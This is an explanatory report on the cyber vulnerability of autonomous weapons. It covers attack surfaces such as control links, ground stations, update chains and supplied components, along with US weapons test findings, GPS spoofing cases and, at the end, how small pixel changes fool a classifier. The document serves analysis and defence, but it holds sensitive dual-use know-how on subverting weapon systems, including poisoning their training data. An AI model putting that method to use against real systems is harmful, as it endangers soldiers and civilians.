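# Cyber vulnerability of autonomous weapons: shared software flaws, mass fratricide and unintended escalation

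## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does it mean to hack one?

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses almost the same definition, which Kerstin Vignard quotes in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. The paper points out that this definition could also cover attacks made purely of computer code, which the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons leaves out. The worry about hacking mostly concerns physical weapons, such as drones and missiles, that depend on software to find their targets.

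In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classifies weapons by how much a person can still do after launch. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen or approved. One example is the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a small Ukrainian attack drone described in NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). A pilot picks the target, and the drone flies the last 500 metres by itself.

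A supervised autonomous weapon attacks on its own while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence system has such a mode for aircraft and missiles that arrive too fast and in too great a number for a crew to approve each shot. At least 30 countries had deployed defences with such modes by April 2015, according to Scharre's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* in Defense One. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can watch the attack and step in before it is over. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radar transmitters without an operator, according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). The unqualified term "autonomous weapon" covers both kinds.

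These labels describe how a force uses a weapon at least as much as its design. Patriot, for example, has an autonomous mode that its crew can choose not to use. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the Lupynis, told NPR that simple image-recognition tools let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly to a target by itself. If so, the step at which a person approves the target may on some drones exist only in software, and anyone able to change the software could remove that step.

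### One drone from launch to impact

NPR watched a Lupynis test flight in a field outside Kyiv, and the flight used most of the parts an attacker might target. The pilot had a control stick and a video monitor, which together form a simple ground station. A control link, which can be a radio, satellite or cable connection, carries orders from the ground station to the weapon and data back. The pilot steered the drone over this link for most of the way.

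On the drone itself, the sensor is a camera. A microcomputer sits next to it and runs a trained model, in this case a neural network that learned from hours of combat footage to recognise vehicles, light armour, tanks and flying objects. The pilot selected a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, and a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on. He let go of the stick. From then on the microcomputer kept correcting the course until the drone reached the car. (The test drone carried no explosive.)

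Once a drone has recognised a car, the decision software holds the rule for whether to attack it. On the Lupynis the rule amounts to "attack what the pilot selected". A fully autonomous drone needs a rule written before launch, for example to attack anything in a given area that the model labels as a tank. It also needs its own navigation, since no pilot steers it there. The Russian Molniya drones that struck the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 offer an example of such navigation. Investigators found terrain images on one drone's computer that it could use to hold its programmed course, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation.

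The last part, the update chain, is away from the battlefield. It consists of the people, servers and tools that collect footage, train the model and copy the finished software onto each drone. Much of this work has to be repeated when the enemy brings in a vehicle the model was not trained to recognize. A change made far enough up the chain reaches every drone that takes the update, whereas a jammer affects only the drones within its range.

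### Disabled, deceived or taken over

A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that an attacker could use. For example, the drone's microcomputer would have a vulnerability if it accepted new software without checking who had made it, and that flaw could exist for years without doing any harm. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw. In the dictionary definition that Vignard cites, "exploit" can mean either the flaw or the program that takes advantage of it, but the distinction matters because a force can know that its weapons contain flaws without knowing whether an enemy has a way to use them. Vignard worries most about "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws that the maker and the operators have not yet discovered.

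Jamming and spoofing don't require a flaw in the code. Jamming means drowning a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot pick it out. If an enemy jammed the control link early in the Lupynis flight, the pilot would lose the picture and the steering. Jamming after the lock would matter much less, because the drone no longer relies on his steering. Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. A transmitter might imitate the pilot's and send steering commands, or it might feed a false position to a drone that navigates by satellite. Scharre also describes "behavioural hacking", in which an enemy sends no false signal but learns how the weapon predictably reacts and sets up a situation that exploits those reactions.

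People use "hacking" loosely for all of these. For the force that owns the weapon, the method matters less than whether the weapon is disabled, deceived or taken over. A disabled drone crashes, wanders off or never launches, and its owner loses the drone and perhaps a defence it was counting on. A deceived drone works as its makers intended but acts on false information, so it might dive on a bus that its software has labelled as an armoured vehicle. A drone that has been taken over follows the attacker's instructions instead of the owner's. The same method can produce different results. For example, spoofing a drone's position deceives it, while spoofing the pilot's commands takes it over.

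Scharre argued in a 2015 article that autonomy might make takeover worse. A cyberattack could ground a modern fighter aircraft, but the attacker would struggle to fly it with a pilot in the cockpit. To steal a remotely piloted drone, the attacker would have to reproduce its controls and then operate it. With an autonomous weapon, the attacker would only need to alter the high-level orders, and the weapon would carry out the rest. This seems right, but it addresses only the work that remains once the attacker has gained access. A weapon with no control link may be harder to break into.

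### The worry and the reply to it

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Scharre published his Defense One article in the week of the 2015 meeting. He wrote that a malfunctioning or hacked autonomous weapon could go on attacking until it ran out of ammunition or someone destroyed it. A software "kill switch" would help only if the control link still worked and the weapon still responded to commands. If many weapons failed in this way together, the result could be mass fratricide, in which many weapons attack their own side's forces at about the same time. He compared the danger to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another drove the Dow Jones share index down nearly 10% within minutes, and he warned that in a crisis the military version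 might be a "flash war".

Scharre argued in a 2016 paper that an autonomous weapon has a higher damage potential (the harm it can do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition) than a semi-autonomous weapon doing the same task, because the semi-autonomous weapon must wait for approval before each attack. If other weapons of the same type share a fault, large numbers could fail at once. He lists hacking as one possible cause of failure, along with enemy manipulation of the weapon's behaviour, unexpected conditions in the environment and ordinary software errors. He assumes that the weapon works properly under most conditions. His claim is therefore about rare failures with very large consequences, and a good record in normal use would not refute it.

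In her 2017 paper, Vignard puts more weight on the shared software. When many weapons run the same code, they all share its vulnerabilities. She grants that traditional weapons have this problem too, but says a flaw in an autonomous weapon might go unnoticed for longer because its operators are further away and interact with it less. She imagines an enemy turning such a weapon against civilians or the force that deployed it. That force might then have to stop using the whole class of weapon while investigators determined whether the cause was a malfunction, a human error or an attack.

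Vignard cites and quotes Scharre's 2016 paper, so their warnings are not independent. Neither Scharre's article nor Vignard's paper describes a case in which hackers made a weapon fire on its own side. Their evidence is indirect: share-trading programs, a Patriot battery that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 with no hacker involved, and Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site.

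The opposing argument is that if a weapon can finish its mission without a control link, the enemy has no link to jam and no channel for false orders. Scharre himself listed jammed communications among the reasons a government might want autonomous weapons, and Vignard notes that some people see them as a more resilient arsenal.

### What forces field in late 2026

Most of what Russia and Ukraine use in quantity is semi-autonomous. According to Meduza, as of August 2026 the two sides had used machine vision at scale only for the final stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. The Lupynis, which dozens of Ukrainian units fly, works this way. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without human involvement. In October, Ukrainian soldiers similarly told Radio Europa Liberă, for *Ucraina testează drone bazate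 pe IA* (2026), that people still make the decision to attack.

Both countries are also testing more autonomous systems. In a June interview summarised in dev.ua's *Fedorov*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, described cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them as "the next step". He has since said that Ukraine's forces are testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August there were no reports of deaths from those trials, and Meduza's summary does not specify what the operators fix in advance. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones over Zaporizhzhia since May.

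Two reports from 2026 go further and describe drones that chose their own targets and killed people. The first appeared on 10 June, in New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Many outlets repeated the claim, but it comes from one man, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he described a trial with ten quadcopters. The trial took place in 2024 and his company has not repeated it, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. The drones flew to the front line and switched to a mode in which they would attack anything they found in a set area. They had no control link and sent back no video.

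People therefore decided only on the area and the launch. If the attack happened as Kokhanovskyy tells it, it was fully autonomous by any of the definitions above. Nobody watched it. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) recounts that piloted drones went to look afterwards and found a couple of dead Russian soldiers. That the quadcopters killed them is an inference. Kyiv has not confirmed the trial, and a Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

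A third report sometimes cited with these describes a test on a range in Sweden. In January 2026 a drone there detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) brought the test to wide notice in September. The drone was a supervised autonomous weapon, because people had defined the mission and its limits and a pilot stood by on a working link throughout, though the pilot did not have to intervene.

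The better-documented killing took place in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three civilians. The original account, a *New York Times* investigation of 24 August, relies on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators who examined the wreckage. They believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station, and that the drone, which had been trained to recognise propane tanks, picked the exact point of attack by itself on the approach. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building and blew up nearby without reaching a tank. On this account, a person chose the place and the kind of object to look for, and the drone chose among the objects it found there.

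The drone was one of a group of about six, none of which was transmitting, and the drones that investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator. This is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone, but it does not show that the drone selected a target, because a much simpler machine can fly to fixed coordinates in radio silence. The computer does not settle the question either, because the Nvidia Jetson Orin is a civilian module that costs a few hundred dollars, and Ukrainian intelligence has found the same one in a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia confirmed the make from photographs that reporters had taken of two other drones from the attack.

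The claim about target selection rests on the drone's code. The Ukrainian experts said it showed what kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack. They could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted the module. Several drones in the attack also failed to explode and came down largely intact. If they all ran the same software, one intact drone was enough to give Ukraine a copy of it.

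## Where can an attacker break in, and what does autonomy add?

With a copy of the Molniya's software, Ukrainian engineers can search it for flaws. To use a flaw against the drones Russia still has, they would also need a way to get data or code into those drones. The points where an attacker could do this make up the weapon's attack surface. Some are on the weapon itself, but many are in the computers that control or update it, or in the factories that supply its parts.

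### Getting at a single weapon

The control link is the easiest part to reach, because anyone within range can transmit on its radio frequency, which is enough to jam it. To give the weapon false orders, an attacker must also imitate the signal's format and get past any encryption or check on the sender's identity. An attacker who manages this can do whatever the pilot could, which on a drone like the Lupynis includes choosing the target.

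An attacker who controls the ground station's computer doesn't have to defeat the encryption on the link, because the station will encrypt false orders along with genuine ones. The attacker can get in over a network connection, with a stolen password, or through someone who plugs in an infected device. *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes what Pentagon test teams could do once inside American weapon systems. One team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Another took control of the operators' terminals, watched in real time what the operators were seeing, and could manipulate the system.

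The weapon's on-board software is harder to reach but worth more. An attacker who can change it could rewrite the rule for what to attack or remove the step at which a person approves the target. The direct way is to touch the weapon, for example during maintenance. The Pentagon calls an outsider with physical access a "near-sider", and GAO gives the example of someone on a tour of a Navy ship. From a distance, the attacker needs a flaw in the code that handles incoming data. Several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were more secure than other systems and typically had no direct internet connection. GAO's answer was that radio and radar receivers are possible ways in as well. (An enemy can also mislead a camera or a trained model without changing any software, but that is deception and not a break-in.)

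Some weapons also pass data to one another. To use such a link, an attacker must either imitate a member of the group by radio or already control one of its drones. The attacker could then send the other drones false target positions, or malicious code if the software that reads the messages has a flaw. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025), Ukrainian intelligence found a Russian drone with a radio module that can connect it to its ground station or to another drone. A flaw in that module could expose both links. Pentagon tests might not reveal how far such an attack could spread. GAO noted in 2018 that they focused mainly on individual systems, although attackers may move from one system to the next.

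### Software that directs a whole fleet

Command software collects reports from many units and sensors and sends back plans and orders. An attacker may need only one user's account, or a flaw in one application running on the software, to learn where a force is and what it intends to do. If the software also assigns targets or missions, the attacker might be able to change the orders sent to many weapons without breaking into the weapons themselves.

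The US Army is building a system of this kind, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), to connect soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Soldiers used the prototype to fire 26 live howitzer missions on a range in Colorado. The system also has applications for drone operations, though it is not itself a weapon. Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, leads the work with partners including the data-analysis company Palantir. It was field-testing a prototype eight weeks after it won the contract.

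Gabriele Chiulli, a chief technology officer at the Army, wrote in an internal memo on 5 September 2025 that "we cannot control who sees what" on the NGC2 prototype (BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, 2025, carrying a Reuters report). Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 flaws still awaiting assessment. Chiulli thought the Army should treat the platform as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain lasting, undetectable access. *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* (Pomerleau, 2025) reports that the memo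 also described "a rush to get capabilities into the system".

The memo is genuine. Breaking Defense obtained it, Reuters saw it, and the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, discussed it publicly. The flaw counts may overstate the risk, because a flaw awaiting assessment may turn out to be harmless. The missing access controls and logs are more serious, because an intruder could use one stolen account to read everything and leave no record.

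Garciga, Chiulli's superior, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and fixing vulnerabilities, and Collins (2025) reports that the Army did this with the developer. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot". Its founder, Palmer Luckey, said whoever leaked it had acted in bad faith. In Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025), he said the company had since turned on features that its Lattice software already had but the first prototype had lacked. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which could be true even if every finding in the memo was right. In these replies, the Army and the companies do not deny that the gaps existed but say they have closed them.

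By August 2026 NGC2 had grown to more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). Army officials said every application now goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the system. In a recent test, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether an attacker had compromised it. This suggests the Army has put in place some of the oversight that Chiulli found missing. However, the account comes from the officials responsible for the system, and Axios gives no test results that outsiders could check.

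The consequences of any remaining flaw would grow as more units join. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for the whole system, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans* (2026). The audit behind that report, GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026), recommends better schedule and cost information but does not establish whether the fixes work.

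### The update chain and bought-in components

To attack through software updates, someone has to break into the developers' computers, the server that distributes the updates, or the machines that install them. The intruder can then at least stop the updates. If the intruder can also make altered software pass as genuine, they could change every weapon that installs it.

In July 2025 an attack stopped a system for distributing modified drone firmware (the basic software inside a device), though no one has shown that it altered the firmware itself. A group of Russian volunteers, Russian Hackers for the Front, makes the firmware, called "1001", for quadcopters from the Chinese company DJI, which Russia and Ukraine both use in large numbers. It removes DJI's limits on height and distance, lets the drone fly without satellite navigation, and switches off the signal that identifies it to drone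 detectors. The group does not publish the firmware because it wants to keep it away from civilians and Ukrainians. Service centres install it from special laptops, or "terminals", that receive updates from a remote server.

Intruders broke into the group's servers, put a false message on the terminals, and shut the servers down, according to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*. Oleg Shakirov writes in *Hackers Disrupt Russia’s Drone Weaponization Network*, the fullest account, that the group told hundreds of service centres to stop using their terminals until further notice. The group first called the risk of tampered firmware extremely low, then checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and reported no changes.

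Both accounts rely on the group's own Telegram messages, and The Record quotes Shakirov, so they don't confirm each other. The breach itself is easy to believe, because the group had little reason to invent something so embarrassing. Its assurance about the firmware is weaker evidence, because the group had an interest in calming its users and a one-week check would miss any earlier change by intruders. Still, nobody has reported tampered drones. Shakirov says the update system was not compromised, so the false messages don't prove that the attackers could have sent altered firmware.

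The attack probably only delayed the conversion of more drones. The network claimed to have converted 250,000 by the end of May 2025, and Shakirov estimates from its figures that each day's pause would delay another 500 to 560. Samuel Bendett, an analyst, had called an earlier total unverifiable. Shakirov finds the totals plausible because the network had more than 400 service centres, so each would need to convert only one or two drones a day. Other versions of modified firmware were available, and there is no evidence that drones already in use stopped working. These were ordinary piloted drones, but the attack matters for autonomous weapons because they also need software updates, and because so many drones relied on a few servers.

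Claims about such attacks can go beyond the evidence. The Kyiv Post reported a claim by Ukrainian military intelligence that an earlier attack on Russian drone software had left Russian forces without access to their drones. Shakirov describes a milder effect from what appears to be the same attack, in February 2024. Users could not update their drone controllers, apparently because the attackers had flooded the servers with traffic. Later in July 2025, hackers said that they had crippled the Russian drone maker Gaskar Group and that thousands of drones would not reach the front soon. The company said it was working normally after "an attempted attack", and The Record could not verify the hackers' account.

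Bought-in components also give attackers a way in. An attacker with access to the supplier can plant a flaw there, or an attacker can buy the part on the open market and look for an existing flaw. Either way, every weapon that contains the part may be vulnerable. The Molniya's Nvidia module and the radio module that Ukraine found, a Chinese copy of an Australian product, are both bought-in components. Vignard worries about civilian technology to which a military adds security afterwards. Many American weapons also use commercial and open-source software. GAO points out that when the developer of such software announces a security fix, the announcement also helps attackers find the flaw in any system that has not installed it.

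Software fixes often reach weapons slowly. Staff on one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. The caution is reasonable, since a faulty fix that would only annoy email users could be catastrophic in a missile. Some weapons can receive fixes only when they return to particular locations.

### What testers found in American weapons

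For its 2018 review, GAO read security test reports on selected weapons that the Pentagon tested during development between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed staff from nine major weapons programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that underwent operational testing in those years had flaws that could have stopped the weapon from doing its job. A two-person test team got into one weapon in an hour and gained full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official objected that such times are a poor measure, since a real enemy could spend months or years trying. Several weapons used commercial or open-source software with the default password unchanged.

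The testers also found that known flaws had not been repaired. In one case the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the new team used the same flaws to take control again. Officials said they had worked out a solution, but a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. Another team got in through 10 flaws that earlier assessments had identified.

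These results may make weapons look less secure than they are. GAO did not choose its nine programmes at random, its examples each come from a single weapon, and a programme may fix a flaw before the weapon enters service. One weapon kept out remote attackers but not insiders or near-siders. Some programme officials complained that the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Testers and the National Security Agency replied that this advantage makes up for limits that testers face and an enemy doesn't, such as a short deadline and a small budget.

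The tests more likely missed flaws than exaggerated them. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. The teams generally used basic to moderately advanced methods and stopped looking once they had found the easiest way in. They did not examine counterfeit parts, and in one case they could not attack the contractor's network, although the weapon relied on it. A weapon that withstood a test may therefore still have openings that the team did not find in the time it had.

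GAO also kept the weapons anonymous and left out many details, so a reader cannot tell whether "full control" included the ability to fire. The results also do not measure how likely an enemy would be to find the same flaws in wartime. Vignard cites the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who had reached a similar conclusion after a 2014 review, but that conclusion is not independent support because it draws on the same testing programme.

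The figures are old, and both the weapons and their defences have changed since, but slow repair remains a concern. In July 2026 the DoW Inspector General (2026), the internal watchdog of what is now the Department of War, warned that irregular scans and delayed fixes could let adversaries move through the department's network and reach sensitive data. The warning was about the network rather than the weapons, but many weapons connect to it.

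### A piloted drone and an autonomous one

Nearly all of these openings also exist in weapons that people operate. Comparing two hypothetical versions of the same attack drone shows what autonomy adds. A pilot steers one by video, while the other flies to an area by itself, searches it, and attacks whatever its software labels a tank.

The autonomous version can operate without a control link during the mission. If it carries no radio receiver, an attacker can't break in that way. Its ground station is also exposed for less time. But someone still has to load the search area and the attack rule before launch, and an intruder on the computer used to load them could change both.

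Many autonomous weapons would probably keep a receiver. The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, expected autonomous systems to have optional communications for supervision and to take software updates over the air. An enemy who got past the checks on such a receiver could deliver new code, which is worse than a false steering command. Removing the pilot therefore protects the weapon from attacks over the link only if the makers remove the link too.

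Autonomy increases the attack surface inside the weapon. An autonomous weapon needs additional code to navigate, avoid collisions, recognise objects and decide whether to attack. More code usually contains more flaws, and the Defense Science Board warned that such complex software would make it harder to find flaws an enemy had planted. Extra sensors bring in more data, which the code must also handle safely. Safety features can also help an attacker, for example if an enemy can trigger the mode that makes a drone abandon its mission and return to base.

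Attackers can also target the images used to train the model, and Vignard lists tampering with such data among the ways to subvert an autonomous weapon. If the model keeps learning after deployment, an enemy could then stage misleading situations to "mis-train" it, in the Board's phrase.

But a weapon can have most of this extra software without being autonomous, as the Lupynis does. Adding navigation and a rule for selecting targets would enlarge its attack surface much less than the step from a simple video drone to the Lupynis did. A ban on letting software choose targets would therefore leave most of the new openings for attackers in place.

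An attacker can reach both versions through suppliers and update servers, because both contain commercial parts and need new software. The autonomous version is more exposed because it relies more on its model, and therefore on retraining, and each update gives an attacker another chance to tamper with it.

The loss of human observation could give an attacker more time, though it doesn't create an opening. A pilot will probably notice if a drone turns round and heads for home, but nobody may notice if an autonomous drone does so while out of contact. Vignard adds that the longer such a weapon stays deployed, the longer an enemy has to find a flaw, and that its owner may be unable to send a fix or call it back. She also expects operators to get used to machines that make surprising but useful choices, which would make a hacked weapon harder to spot. Hall (2017), a retired US Air Force colonel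 who worked on autonomy for the Joint Staff, argues in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* that the machine lacks the common sense a person would use to recognise faulty data.

The American tests give some reason to doubt how much human observation helps. One team worked inside a weapon's systems for several weeks without anyone detecting it. Another was deliberately "noisy" and still went unnoticed. When testers rebooted one system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. On another, the intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers but was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. People may be much better at noticing a drone that flies the wrong way than an intruder in its computer. If so, removing the pilot takes away the most protection against attacks that visibly change what the weapon does, including those that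 turn it against its own side.

The Board saw one advantage for the defence. The Pentagon would probably control more of the software in an autonomous weapon than in its office networks, which rely heavily on commercial products, and could build in more protection from the start. This comparison does not cover piloted drones. The Molniya, whose makers used a civilian computer and left the software unencrypted, also suggests that a force in a hurry may not build in that protection.

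Autonomy enlarges the attack surface in the software and the organisation that produces it, but not necessarily in the radio link. Counting the openings would not show whether a piloted or an autonomous weapon is safer, because some openings are much harder to exploit than others. Any enemy with a transmitter in range can try to jam a piloted drone. An attack on the update chain takes preparation and skill, and may fail, but it could affect far more weapons. Autonomy probably makes small, local attacks less common and leaves a force more exposed to rare, large ones.

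### Few tests of autonomous weapons

This judgement relies on reasoning, because none of the published evidence compares a piloted and an autonomous version of the same weapon under attack. GAO did not sort its results by degree of autonomy. The Defense Science Board based its warnings on briefings and its members' expertise, and reported no break-in tests of its own.

The obvious body to run such a comparison is the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which judges whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported in January 2025 that the testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against AI, cyberattacks and electronic warfare. By then DOT&E had prepared a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which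 it expected to publish by early fiscal year 2025, according to its 2024 *Executive Summary*.

DOT&E's newest report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), suggests that the gap remains. In its introduction, acting director Carroll Quade calls for "significant and sustained investments" in test facilities so that testers can check weapons' performance and imitate threats that use AI and other new technology. Quade lists autonomy among the fields that testers must keep up with. In its 2025 chapter on test resources, DOT&E asks the armed services to connect autonomous systems to the outdoor ranges where live aircraft and ground threats train against simulated weapons. Both passages describe what testers need and give no break-in rates to compare with GAO's findings.

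Even with better facilities, testing would be incomplete. Quade acknowledges that live tests cannot cover all combat situations and that simulations have to fill part of the gap. The Defense Science Board warned in 2016 that testers cannot exhaustively test software that learns, because its behaviour changes as it takes in more data. A weapon that passes a security test might need another after an update or more time in the field.

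Meanwhile the office has lost more than half its staff and cut the number of programmes it oversees from 251 to 152, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group that campaigns for independent weapons testing. On 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, which the Pentagon said would strengthen operational security. A list of weaknesses can indeed help an enemy, but the law requires the office to give Congress an unclassified report each year. In mid-August anyone who knew a report's address could still open it, but viewing the current list of programmes the office oversees now requires a government access card.

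## Can a weapon be deceived without being broken into?

GAO's test teams looked for ways into a weapon's computer. A weapon that kept them all out could still attack the wrong thing, because it acts on data from its receivers and cameras, which an enemy can influence from outside. The enemy might make the weapon miscalculate its position, disguise an object in front of its camera, or provoke a predictable reaction from the software. With more time, an enemy might also tamper with the images developers use to train its model.

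### False positions

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from signals that are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out or replace them. If false signals make a drone's receiver report a position 5 kilometres east of the true one, an autopilot steering for a target will bring the drone down 5 kilometres west of it. A fully autonomous weapon ordered to attack anything in an assigned area would search an area shifted by the same distance. In Kokhanovskyy's account of the ten quadcopters, the assigned area was the only limit people had set on the attack.

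*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes a test of false GPS signals at White Sands Missile Range on 19 June 2012. The US Department of Homeland Security had invited their University of Texas team, and UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) presents the result as a first. The target was an unmodified civilian drone about 1.5 metres long, of a kind that police forces use. It was hovering about 18 metres up when the team began transmitting from a hilltop 620 metres away. The false signals made the receiver report that the drone was rising, so the autopilot flew it downwards.

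The drone also carried an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors. It used the altimeter instead of the satellite signals to measure its height. But its software still took vertical speed from the satellite signals, and this was enough to force it down. Extra sensors protect a drone only if its software compares their readings and rejects the wrong one.

The team controlled the drone in three dimensions, but only briefly and with a safety pilot standing by. To steer it to a chosen place, they would have had to know its true position to within metres at all times and predict how its autopilot would react. Shepard and colleagues conclude that it is easy to make a drone crash but hard to control it precisely. They attacked civilian GPS signals. Military ones are encrypted, and the team thought these would be "incredibly difficult to spoof".

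This is one reason to doubt Iran's account of how it captured an RQ-170, a CIA surveillance drone, in December 2011. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer said that jamming cut the drone's communications and forced it onto autopilot, and that false positions then made it land in Iran as if it had reached its base in Afghanistan. A senior US official told Fox News that the claim was "ludicrous", and American officials denied that any weapon or technology had brought the drone down. Specialists interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Did Iran hijack the 'beast'?* said that Iran would have had to solve at least three major technical problems.

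Shepard and colleagues call the Iranian claims "highly questionable", though they mention a conjecture that would explain them, which is that the drone switched to civilian signals when Iran jammed the military ones. The drone Iran obtained had only minor damage, which is consistent with both the engineer's story and a malfunction followed by a gentle landing. Both governments had reasons to distort the truth, and the detailed account comes from one anonymous source.

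Spoofing is now routine in the war in Ukraine. A Ukrainian system named Lima makes satellite navigation receivers near Kyiv report that they are in the capital of Peru. *New York Times* reporters travelling to see its antennas had to stop when it spoofed the receiver in their guide's car, according to *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) by RNTF, a foundation that promotes backups to satellite navigation. Ukraine says Lima diverted thousands of Russian drones in three months, but Udinmwen (2026) reports no independent confirmation in *Ukraine's GPS spoofing weapon sends Russian drones toward Peru*. RNTF also warns that governments at war sometimes spread misinformation about such systems. The car incident shows that Lima can fool a civilian receiver, but it doesn't confirm that Lima diverted thousands of drones.

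A drone knocked off course can still kill people. *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen* (Stanovych, 2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, says electronic warfare can neither shoot down nor redirect the drones attacking Kyiv. He also says jamming has forced them to select targets with their on-board systems, according to *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). If those systems include a trained model like the Molniya's, the jamming turns a weapon aimed at a place a person chose into one that picks its own target.

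Ukrainian drones have gone astray as well. Russian transmitters in Kaliningrad jam and spoof GPS, which affects the routes of Ukrainian attack drones, according to Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026). After a Ukrainian drone hit an empty fuel depot in Latvia in May, a Ukrainian official said Russia was diverting such drones by spoofing (Höller, *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*, 2026). Estonia's defence minister has counted 39 entries into Estonian airspace and six drones that fell there, one of which struck a power plant's chimney. He lists route-setting mistakes among the possible causes (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Spoofing is a plausible explanation for many of these cases, but the official who offered it had an interest in blaming Russia.

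One response is to navigate by something other than satellites. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has equipped its long-range Geran attack drones with stored images of the terrain, which a drone can compare with the view from its camera. A false satellite signal then loses most of its value, but the drone depends on what its camera can see. Stanovych (2026), in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, reports Beskrestnov's warning that Ukraine may have to switch off road and highway lights if such drones attack in large numbers at night.

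### How a small change fools a classifier

An adversarial input is an object, image or signal designed to make a trained model give a wrong answer. Vignard gives the example of a self-driving car whose model mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed-limit sign. A very simple classifier shows how this can happen even when the alteration is slight.

Suppose the classifier multiplies the brightness of each pixel, xᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, that it learned in training, and adds the results into a score:

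s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

It reports "tank" if s is above zero and "no tank" if s is below zero. The images for which s is exactly zero form the decision boundary. An attacker now changes every pixel by a small amount ε, making it darker where the weight is positive and brighter where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score a little, and together they lower it by

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

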